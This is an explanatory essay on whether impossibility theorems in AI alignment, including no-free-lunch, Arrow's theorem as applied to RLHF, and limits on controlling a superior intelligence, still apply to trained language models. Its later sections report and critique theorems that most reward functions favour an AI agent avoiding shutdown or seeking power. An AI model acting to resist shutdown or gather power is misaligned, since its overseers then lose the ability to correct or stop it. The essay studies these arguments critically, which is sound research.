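# Impossibility theorems as lasting knowledge about AI alignment

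## What an impossibility theorem about AI says

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing meeting stated conditions can achieve a particular goal. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Its researchers have proved such theorems about inferring a person's values from behaviour, agents that let people switch them off, optimising an imperfect measure of a goal, programs that reason about their own proofs, and predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Most of the proofs assume no particular AI design, so some researchers expect them to stay useful however engineers build AI in future. Others reply that real systems do not meet the conditions and that the theorems constrain them very little.

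*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty results that bear on AI and sorts them by mechanism. Some are limits of logical deduction that descend from work by Gödel and Turing in the 1930s. In others, different hidden causes produce identical observations, so no amount of data can separate them. Others arise because finite evidence leaves too many possible generalisations, because several desirable properties exclude one another, or because a computation would need more time or memory than anyone has. The survey marks several entries as unproved and notes that others hold only under strict or limited assumptions.

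### The form of the theorem

An impossibility theorem about AI has the form "nothing that satisfies premises P reaches goal G." The premises are conditions the proof assumes. "Nothing" covers a class of objects, such as all agents, all learning algorithms or all computer programs, and the theorem describes that class within a framework, a particular kind of mathematical model. The proof usually supposes that some object satisfies P and reaches G, then derives a contradiction. Anything in the class that does reach G therefore breaks at least one premise.

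An impossibility theorem can be permanently true and still not matter to a given person. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge divides every angle into three equal parts. Archimedes had a method that does it, using a ruler with two marks. The two results do not conflict, because Wantzel's theorem assumes an unmarked straightedge, so it does not limit a draughtsman who has a marked ruler.

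A correctly proved theorem about AI also stays true whatever is invented later. A new kind of system may not satisfy the theorem's premises, in which case the theorem doesn't show whether the impossibility holds for that system. Checking whether a given system satisfies the premises requires examining the system, not just the proof.

Wantzel's theorem rules out a method for trisecting every angle with compass and straightedge. A right angle is easy to trisect this way, but a 60-degree angle is impossible. The theorem is therefore a worst-case result, meaning that it concerns the hardest instance of a problem, which may differ from the instances people meet in practice. Worst-case results are common in work on AI safety because, as Brcic and Yampolskiy describe it, safety is a search for worst-case guarantees, which researchers model as a game against an ideal adversary.

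### A worked example: no free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem is about learning from examples. David Wolpert proved several versions of it in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner sees the correct label (tasty or not) for six kinds and has to guess the labels of the other two. Those two can be labelled in four ways, so the learner has four possible guesses. The table gives the share of the two unseen bowls that each guess gets wrong.

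| Guess | Truth: yes, yes | Truth: yes, no | Truth: no, yes | Truth: no, no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| yes, no | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| no, yes | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| no, no | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

If all four labellings are equally likely, every guess has an expected error of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. This is true however the learner arrived at its guess, so the table applies to a large neural network, a lookup table and a program that always answers "no". Such a result is architecture-agnostic, meaning that it holds for any agent, learner or program, whatever its internal design.

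Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a general version for any number of labels. With k labels, and all labellings equally likely, every algorithm's expected error on unseen inputs is (k − 1)/k, which is one half for two labels and nine tenths for ten. This is because the labels already seen give no information about the others, so any guess about an unseen input is right with probability 1/k.

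The premise that does the work is "equally likely". It is a strange thing to assume. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, a person who had seen a blue sky for a thousand years would have to consider a green one just as likely tomorrow. Suppose instead that all six bowls seen so far were tasty and that tastiness tends to run through a whole batch, so that "yes, yes" has probability 70% and each other labelling 10%. Now the guess "yes, yes" has an expected error of 20%, and "no, no" has one of 80%. Learning has become possible. (Lattimore and Hutter replace the equal weights with a bias towards simple patterns, and prove that some algorithm then beats chance.)

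The theorem's conclusion can still hold when its premise fails. Suppose "yes, yes" and "no, no" each have a probability of 50%, and the mixed labellings never occur. The four labellings are no longer equally likely, but every guess still averages 50%, as the first and fourth columns of figures show. The original proof assumed more than it needed. A critic who wants to show that learning can succeed therefore has to show that the premise fails in a way that helps the learner. Wolpert (2020) makes this point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* Knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose an algorithm.

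Wolpert also treats the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things and does not suggest that it describes the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald criticize his older slogan that all learning algorithms are equivalent. They argue that the uniform weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert never justified this assumption. They seem to be right about the slogan. But they keep a weaker theorem that uses no probabilities over labellings: for any learner, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other learner does well. The table shows this, since every row contains a 100% and every column contains a 0%.

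The weaker theorem is a worst-case result, and it is harder to escape because it has one fewer premise. But it shows only that every learner has a bias that will make it fail on some problem, not that anyone will ever encounter that problem. The proof in the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows how close the two versions are. It first averages a learner's error over all labellings, finds that the average is at least a quarter, and concludes that the learner must do badly on at least one labelling. The uniform distribution is only a tool in this proof, since it does not appear in the conclusion.

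Another premise is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of a "learner". These theorems define a learner as a fixed rule that takes data and returns guesses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods also take a model of the problem, chosen by the user, and so are not learners in this sense until someone supplies that model.

### Policies, rewards and preferences

Most theorems about alignment concern agents, and they borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces these terms with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. A reward function is a rule that gives each combination of situation and action a number for how good it is. Here the reward is 1 when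 the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A policy can also be random, giving each action a probability.

Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

max over π of E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here, s and a are the situation and action at each step, E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

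Economists and decision theorists use an older notion, the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, it prefers an even chance of 10 or 0 (expected utility 5) to a certain 4. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives maximising expected utility as the standard definition of a rational agent, but adds that a real agent can only approximate it.

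The classic argument that an agent should have a utility function comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, the agent chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. An agent with incomplete preferences does neither for some pairs of options.

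An unranked pair is easy to confuse with a tie, but you can distinguish them by adding a small bonus to one option. If someone finds two jobs equally good, an extra pound in pay will decide between them. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career in music will probably still be unable to rank them after the extra pound. A single utility function cannot represent this second person's preferences, because it gives each career a number, and two numbers are always either equal or ranked. Every theorem about utility maximisers therefore assumes completeness, even if completeness is not listed among its premises.

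### From designed agents to trained language models

Until about 2020, most alignment theorists pictured an agent designed around an explicit goal. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of advanced AI. They start from the idea that one could encode some preferences as a utility function and evaluate how much expected utility an agent would produce if somebody built it. They then discuss what this leaves out, such as how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself.

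Nobody knew what advanced AI systems would look like, and MIRI openly gave this as its reason for concentrating on formal foundations. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to study problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred.

The AI systems that arrived were language models. Developers first pretrain a neural network, adjusting it until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. At this stage nobody writes down a goal for the model to pursue. The essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, emphasises this. A forum thread, *does a llm have a utility function*, quotes its argument that such training involves no choice of a utility function and that the resulting model need not behave as a utility maximiser.

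Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, draw a similar contrast between today's models and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that turns the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips. They write that models that imitate human text do not appear to be maximisers of any kind. But they caution that developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on long chains of reasoning, rewarding correct answers in subjects such as mathematics where a computer can check them, and that this may make the models more like the maximiser Bostrom imagined. This caution has become more relevant since, by Lambert's account, reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power that goes into leading models.

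A pretrained model continues text and is not yet much of an assistant. When Lambert gave one the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then ran on into scraps of web pages. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped. An important part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps:

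1. Developers train the pretrained model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to respond to requests.
2. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%.
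3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose method later models followed, with roughly 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third. Developers still use the method as one part of a longer process. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes pretraining on text from the internet and other sources, followed by training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Crowd workers still help by choosing the answers they prefer.

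The mathematics of the older paradigm is still in use. RLHF brings back a reward function, but a learned one, which Lambert calls at best a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the true goal. A statistical review that shares the title of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the second step as inferring a hidden utility function from noisy human choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and finds that preferences, under the name of reward or utility, dominate both the theory and the practice of alignment.

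In the older picture, the utility function was inside the agent and explained its choices. In RLHF, the reward model is a training tool, and developers release a policy that it helped to shape. The procedure does not guarantee that the finished model pursues the reward or has complete preferences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that a model trained only on human text has no goals of its own, and that instruction training and RLHF typically give it some. Experiments are needed to determine how closely the resulting model resembles a utility maximiser. A thermostat also acts repeatedly in a room that its own actions change, whereas standard RLHF treats each answer as a single action with a single score. A theorem about long sequences of choices may therefore not apply during training, but may apply to much of what the model does once it works as an agent.

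The no-free-lunch theorem applies to trained language models as well as designed agents, since training a language model by a fixed procedure is also a way of getting from data to guesses. It doesn't limit them much in practice because the world's patterns are not uniformly random. Whether a theorem about utility maximisers applies to a model, however, depends on facts about the model itself, and those can change from one generation to the next. Which of the theorems written for designed agents also apply to trained language models?

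## The case that impossibility theorems outlast changes of architecture

A theorem about every learner or every agent already covers trained language models, as long as they fit its definition of a learner or an agent. This is the main reason to expect such theorems to last. Researchers have to repeat an experiment on each new model, but a proof that no learning algorithm reaches some goal applies to future models in advance, and no new architecture can refute it. This matters in AI safety because researchers want to prepare for systems that don't exist yet and so can't be tested.

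An impossibility theorem can apply to real systems despite unrealistic assumptions if those assumptions make the task easier. Proofs about alignment often assume, for example, that the designer has unlimited computing power or that people never make mistakes. If a goal is impossible even under these conditions, it is also impossible under realistic ones. Assumptions that make the task harder can limit a theorem's relevance. A proof that no agent can succeed in every conceivable environment may have little bearing on an agent that will only ever meet a few.

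### Principles and proofs

Theorems also depend on a framework, and frameworks change. In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth advised colleagues to look for principles simple and general enough to survive the next paradigm. His main example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that every symmetry of the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Energy, for instance, is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. Noether's proof covered only classical physics. The proof did not carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle did, and Wentworth considers it simpler and more elegant there.

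The example does not show that a theorem itself will cover future systems. Noether's theorem is still true of classical systems, but it matters to quantum physicists because a similar result, which needed a new proof, holds in their framework. Likewise, something like the theorems about utility maximisers may or may not hold for each new kind of agent. Wentworth's tests for what will carry over, simplicity and generality, are rules of thumb.

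Wentworth also had a practical reason to look for lasting principles. Knowing where the current framework fails leaves too many candidates for the next one, and old principles narrow the search. Einstein, for example, arrived at special relativity by reinterpreting mathematics that physicists already had from electrodynamics. Wentworth expected the next paradigm in AI within five years, since the field had moved from image classifiers to image generators and then to language models in the previous ten years.

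The essay is about principles in general, and most of its examples are not impossibility theorems. One of Wentworth's own results comes close to being one, since it shows that information passed along a long enough chain can only be lost completely or preserved almost perfectly.

Wentworth gave interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, as an example of knowledge that does not last. Chris Olah's team had done impressive work on networks that handle images, but Wentworth thought the team had to restart from roughly zero when the field moved to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A reader disagreed, noting that the team had made quick progress on transformers. The reader credited the idea of circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that together do an identifiable job and recur in similar forms across networks.

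The reader seems to be right, so theorems are not the only knowledge that lasts. But the idea that carried over was a general one. A detailed map of an image network does not describe a language model, and this fits Wentworth's advice better than his own example did. Researchers also had to look inside transformers to learn that the idea still worked. With a theorem, they would have had to check whether transformers meet its premises.

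### Working inwards from the limits

Brcic and Yampolskiy base a research strategy on impossibility theorems. They want AI safety to start from hypothesised limits and work inwards to current technology, because they think research that starts from current systems is always catching up. They list five mechanisms behind the theorems (deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability) and hope the list will help people find new ones. In their view, most of the theorems come from a mismatch in size, such as having finite evidence but infinitely many possible models.

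None of the five mechanisms depends on how engineers build AI. But a theorem can be so general that it loses its practical meaning. The survey discusses a proof by Yampolskiy that people cannot keep explicit control of a superior intelligence, meaning control in which the system carries out every command literally. The proof relies on self-referential commands, such as an order to disobey. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that it applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to a person's attempts at self-control. Since people control themselves well enough for most purposes, the theorem must rule out something much stricter than the control they need.

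In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, basing part of the argument on theorems about how hard it is to check programs and neural networks. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that narrow problems, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, may be solvable under restricted conditions. But a general guarantee has to cover the worst case, so Großmann considers worst-case theorems the right way to judge whether one is possible.

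Großmann adds that rare failures matter at scale. If a system fails once in ten million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails a hundred times a day. This is a good reason to care about rare failures, but worst-case theorems don't give a failure rate, which has to be measured.

### Arrow's theorem

The best example of a lasting impossibility theorem is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. It concerns rules for combining several people's rankings into one collective ranking. An obvious rule is to take a majority vote on each pair of options, but this can fail with just three voters:

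| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The three majorities form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them.

Arrow showed that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give the conditions. The rule has to accept any combination of individual rankings and return a complete and transitive ranking. (Transitive means that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.) It should also satisfy three requirements:

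- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- No dictator: there is no one person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.

If there are at least three options and at least two voters (but finitely many), no rule satisfies all three requirements.

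The proof uses the same cycle. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking follows its members whenever they agree about a pair. By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive. Split any decisive group into two parts. Suppose that the first part votes like voter 1, the second like voter 2, and everyone outside the group like voter 3. Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. There are then two possibilities:

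1. A is above C. Only the first part prefers A to C, so it has won against everyone else.
2. A is not above C. Then B is above A, which only the second part prefers, so the second part has won against everyone else.

A separate step uses unanimity and independence to show that a group that wins one such contest wins them all, so one of the two parts is decisive by itself. Repeating the split produces smaller and smaller decisive groups until only one person, the dictator, is left.

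As with Noether, the idea behind Arrow's theorem outlasted its first formulation, which needed repair. In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, Murakami (1961) agreed that J. H. Blau was right to criticise and revise that formulation. Blau's revision used much stronger assumptions, and Murakami set out to show that the damage was less serious than it looked.

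Real voting systems have to give up at least one of the conditions. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson is that avoiding dictators and vetoes means weakening independence. They give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Of two other well-known methods, instant runoff elects A and ranked pairs elects B.

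The same example shows how the Borda count violates independence, because the order of B and C depends on where voters rank A. Suppose the four voters who rank the options C, A, B move A to last place. They still prefer C to B, so nobody has changed their mind about those two. But B gains four points and now beats C by 28 to 25.

### From voters to raters

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, discussed Arrow's theorem in connection with AI objectives but set it aside. Eckersley thought that it came from constraints that "may not apply to AI systems". One was that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and the other was the need to give people an incentive to vote honestly. (The second is not one of Arrow's conditions. It belongs to a related theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite.)

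Eckersley relied instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about which populations are better than others. In these theorems, several plausible ethical principles together produce a cycle, much like the three voters. Learning the objective from people does not help if the result is a score for each outcome, because scores always form a ranking and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Eckersley proposed objectives that leave some pairs unranked, and proved that at least two pairs in the cycle must be unranked, because if only one were, transitivity would rank it.

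Eckersley's first constraint applies to RLHF because raters' choices don't record how much better one answer is than the other. The 2026 monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats a reward model fitted to several people's comparisons as a rule for combining their preferences. Such a model must therefore violate one of Arrow's conditions, and developers usually don't state which one.

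Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what standard RLHF gives up. They consider an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Training then produces rewards r such that, for every answer y:

probability that y beats a random rival = average over rivals z of 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher reward always has a higher probability of winning. Ranking answers by how often they beat a random rival is the Borda count, so RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

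| Arrow's condition | Does standard RLHF satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| At least three options and two voters | Yes. A prompt has many possible answers, and many people compare them. |
| Accepts any combination of rankings | Yes in the ideal case. In practice each person compares only a few answers. |
| Returns a complete, transitive ranking | Yes. The rewards are numbers. |
| No dictator | Yes, when training pools many people's choices. |
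| Unanimity | Yes in the ideal case, but not always with a restricted reward model. |
| Independence | No. |

This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each one counts as another rival. Suppose the options in the 23-voter example are answers to a prompt. With only B and C available, B wins by 13 to 10. Adding A puts C ahead by 25 to 24, and adding a paraphrase of A extends the lead to 40 to 35. Copies of A help C because C does better against A than B does. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

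Arrow's theorem concerns choices among three or more options. RLHF involves such choices even though raters compare only two answers at a time, because the reward model has to put every answer to a prompt on one scale. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) proves that majority voting works well on yes-or-no issues, even with only a sample of the population, if the sample is large enough. But for issues with at least three outcomes, Qiu proves versions of Arrow's theorem that hold when the rule sees only a sample of people and issues.

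Another way out is to stop asking for a ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a policy directly on the comparisons, without scoring each answer. For the three-voter cycle, its ideal policy would give each answer a third of the time. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) keeps the reward model but uses training losses that imitate different voting rules, so developers can choose which conditions to give up. Arrow's theorem still holds for RLHF, but it leaves developers several methods to choose from.

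Unanimity can fail too, for a reason unrelated to Arrow's theorem. Real reward models cannot score each answer independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its numerical features, with the weights learned in training. It proves that under a broad family of training losses, including the standard one, the model can give one answer a higher reward even when every rater prefers the other.

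Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this with a single rater and a fixed limit on the size of the weights. Here is a version of their example with numbers filled in:

| Answer | Features | Rater's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so the rater prefers C to B. The learned weights are about 1.00 and 0.06, which puts B above C. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs markedly from the other two on the first feature, so training puts nearly all the available weight there. B and C are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the training loss. With several raters, disagreement can keep the weights small even without a fixed limit.

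Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that unanimity matters most when developers train a model on a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. Each principle then acts as a voter, and a few principles will agree more often than many people will.

These newer theorems are more specific than Arrow's. Arrow's theorem applies to any reward model that ranks answers, but it does not establish which condition will fail. Ge and colleagues show that unanimity fails, but they assume, among other things, a linear reward model and a particular family of losses. Hollender and Kraiczy extend this result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights, which are still far simpler than a language model. Ge and colleagues also construct a rule for linear models that satisfies unanimity by combining the rankings differently. Hollender and Kraiczy keep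 the usual training method but change the data. They prove that linear reward models satisfy unanimity in an idealised setting where the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount.

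## The case that their premises fail for real systems

A theorem about every learner or every agent usually has further premises, and critics argue that real systems don't satisfy them. For example, a proof may assume a world much less orderly than the real one, or a prediction drawn from the theorem may assume that training picks an agent's goals at random.

### The real universe as a special case

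Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes the argument briefly in *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. He accepts that no strategy outperforms the others on average over all possible universes, but argues that people live in only one universe, and it is far more ordered and predictable than most.

Yudkowsky also gives a test for any claim that such a theorem rules out machine intelligence. The human brain is a physical system, so the same reasoning should apply to it. Since people are intelligent, the reasoning must be wrong somewhere. This test covers only what people can already do. People learn and plan, so no theorem can rule out a physical system that does both as well as they do. But nobody can guarantee that another person will always behave well, so the test does not count against theorems about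 guaranteed alignment.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for the second law of thermodynamics. It can also be seen as a no-free-lunch theorem, and it does rule out perpetual motion machines in this universe. A critic therefore has to check the premises of each theorem of this kind and can't dismiss them all together.

The Arbital entry conflates two claims. The first is that a theorem does not apply because a premise is false, as with the average over all universes. The second is that a theorem applies but matters little, because people can manage without the goal it rules out. Yudkowsky's example of protein folding illustrates the second. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is, roughly speaking, an NP-hard problem, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky infers that some real proteins never reach their lowest-energy shape. This limit on nature does little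 harm, because organisms only need proteins that reliably fold in a particular way.

These claims need different evidence. To show that a theorem does not apply, a critic has to find a false premise, and, as the oatmeal example showed, that premise must fail in a way that helps. A critic who argues that a theorem matters little has to show that something short of the goal is good enough, which depends on what people need.

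### Replacing the uniform distribution

For the no-free-lunch theorem, critics can say exactly what happens when the premise changes. To favour simple patterns, Lattimore and Hutter measure a pattern's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million ones in a row has a short description ("one million ones"), while a record of a million coin tosses usually needs about a million bits. The weight of a pattern x is

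M(x) = sum of 2^−length(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each extra bit in a program halves its contribution, so simple patterns get much more weight than complex ones.

Suppose a learner has seen the labels of all but a few inputs, and every label so far is 1. The pattern "always 1" keeps at least a fixed share of the total weight however many inputs there are, while the combined share of the patterns that start with all those ones and then change shrinks towards zero. A learner that guesses 1 in this case, and does no worse than chance in all other cases, has an expected error below one half.

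Lattimore and Hutter call this result extremely weak, since the improvement may be tiny. They prove a more useful one about a learner that always adopts the simplest pattern consistent with the labels it has seen. If a small share θ of n inputs has labels, and chance decides which ones, the learner's error rate on the rest is at most roughly

2K / (θn)

where K is the complexity of the true pattern in bits. For a pattern of 500 bits and a million inputs, of which a tenth have labels, the limit is about 1%. (The formula leaves out some constants.) No computer can run this method exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every pattern, but compression software can approximate it.

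Choosing the examples at random is important. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the sixteen four-digit binary numbers, each labelled with its own first digit. A learner that sees only the eight numbers starting with 0 will probably adopt the rule "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A bias towards simplicity works well when the examples cover the kinds of case that will come up later.

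Neural networks also have a strong bias of some kind. In 2022 Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in four-digit addition. Networks trained this way generalise to new problems. There are 19,999 possible answers, so if training chose at random among all the functions that fit the 992 examples, the network would get only about one new problem in 19,999 right. Addition is a simple pattern, so the result is consistent with a bias towards simplicity, but one task can't show how general that bias is. Such a bias also wouldn't be enough to identify a person's values.

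### Why most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown

A well-known group of theorems about shutdown also involves counting possibilities. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studied what optimal policies have in common across reward functions. For example, suppose a robot will end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden. It maximises its average reward over the long run, so it goes wherever the reward is highest. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. If the robot had nine rooms to choose from, avoiding shutdown would be optimal for 90% of the assignments.

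Turner and colleagues prove a general version. For any reward function, they consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, and the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rearrangements. They apply this to Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost is stuck in one "game over" state, but a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own scoring.

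The paper treats avoiding shutdown as a case of seeking power, and defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It measures an agent's power in a state by the best reward the agent can expect from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose between two states gets 2/3.

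The power-seeking result is not strictly an impossibility theorem, since some reward functions do favour shutdown. But people use it like one, as a general reason to expect trouble from agents that nobody has built yet. Turner and colleagues are more cautious. They prove results about optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and they state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so an agent's reward function is not arbitrary.

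*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the premise that the agent is optimal. It assumes only that the agent's decision-making is retargetable, meaning that changing its reward function or some other parameter can redirect it from one outcome to another. Many imperfect agents meet this condition.

### Adding the effects of training

Developers train agents towards particular behaviour, so a count of all possible reward functions may not reveal much about the agents they end up with. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take training into account. They assume that a trained agent has learned a goal in the form of a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. Their argument has four steps:

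1. Many reward functions would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. Krakovna and Kramar call these the training-compatible goals and assume that the agent learns one of them. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.
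2. The agent then enters a new situation, from which it can reach only states that it never visited in training. One action shuts it down permanently. Other actions lead to recurrent states, which the agent can keep returning to, such as a charging station. Rearranging the rewards of these unvisited states does not affect behaviour in training, so the result is another training-compatible goal.
3. Take a goal that makes shutdown optimal and swap the rewards of shutdown and the charging station. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the charging station's reward repeatedly. After the swap, avoiding shutdown is better.
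4. Each suitable recurrent state provides a different swap. If there are n of them, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is 90%.

The third step works only if the agent cares enough about the future. With γ as the discount factor, the discounted number of visits to the charging station must be more than 1. Suppose the agent gets there on the tenth step and then stays. The discounted number of visits is γ⁹ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + …, which equals γ⁹/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 this is about 3.9. The table shows what the swap does if all other states have a reward of zero. (Both values leave out a factor of γ that they share.)

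| | Reward for shutdown | Reward per visit to the station | Value of shutting down | Value of going to the station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 10 | 2 | 10 | 7.7 |
| After the swap | 2 | 10 | 2 | 38.7 |

For γ = 0.5, the discounted number of visits is only 0.004. The station would be worth 0.04 after the swap, still less than the 2 for shutting down, so the argument fails for an agent this impatient.

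It can also fail if rewards are negative. Suppose the agent can choose only between shutdown, which gives a reward of −1 once, and a state that gives −2 at every step. A patient agent prefers shutdown, and still does if the two rewards are swapped, because getting −2 once is better than getting −1 forever. Krakovna and Kramar therefore assume that no reward is negative.

The four steps only count goals. To turn the count into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the training-compatible goals. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then at least n/(n + 1). They call this a simplifying assumption and ask for research into how likely all their assumptions are to hold.

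### Does training choose at random?

The philosopher Thorstad (2026) rejects the equal-likelihood assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, which also disputes shutdown theorems by Elliott Thornley that have different premises. Thorstad imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. This person could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. If every goal that fitted past experience were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall with each extra option. But someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will almost certainly not steal an albino snake either.

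Thorstad argues that trained models generalise in a similar way. They learn to represent features such as theft and danger, and they respond to those features in new situations. A model that has learned to honour ordinary shutdown requests may therefore honour an unfamiliar one. Thorstad accepts that models sometimes generalise badly and that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests, but points out that the theorem establishes neither claim.

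The addition experiment supports Thorstad, because the equal-likelihood assumption is the no-free-lunch premise applied to goals. If all functions were equally likely, a network trained on 992 sums would be almost useless on the rest. Turner has also become critical of this kind of reasoning, and later joked about being an expert on irrelevant counting arguments after writing two papers of them. Turner regretted spending thousands of hours on the theorems because of a mistaken belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward, but has also said that the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function.

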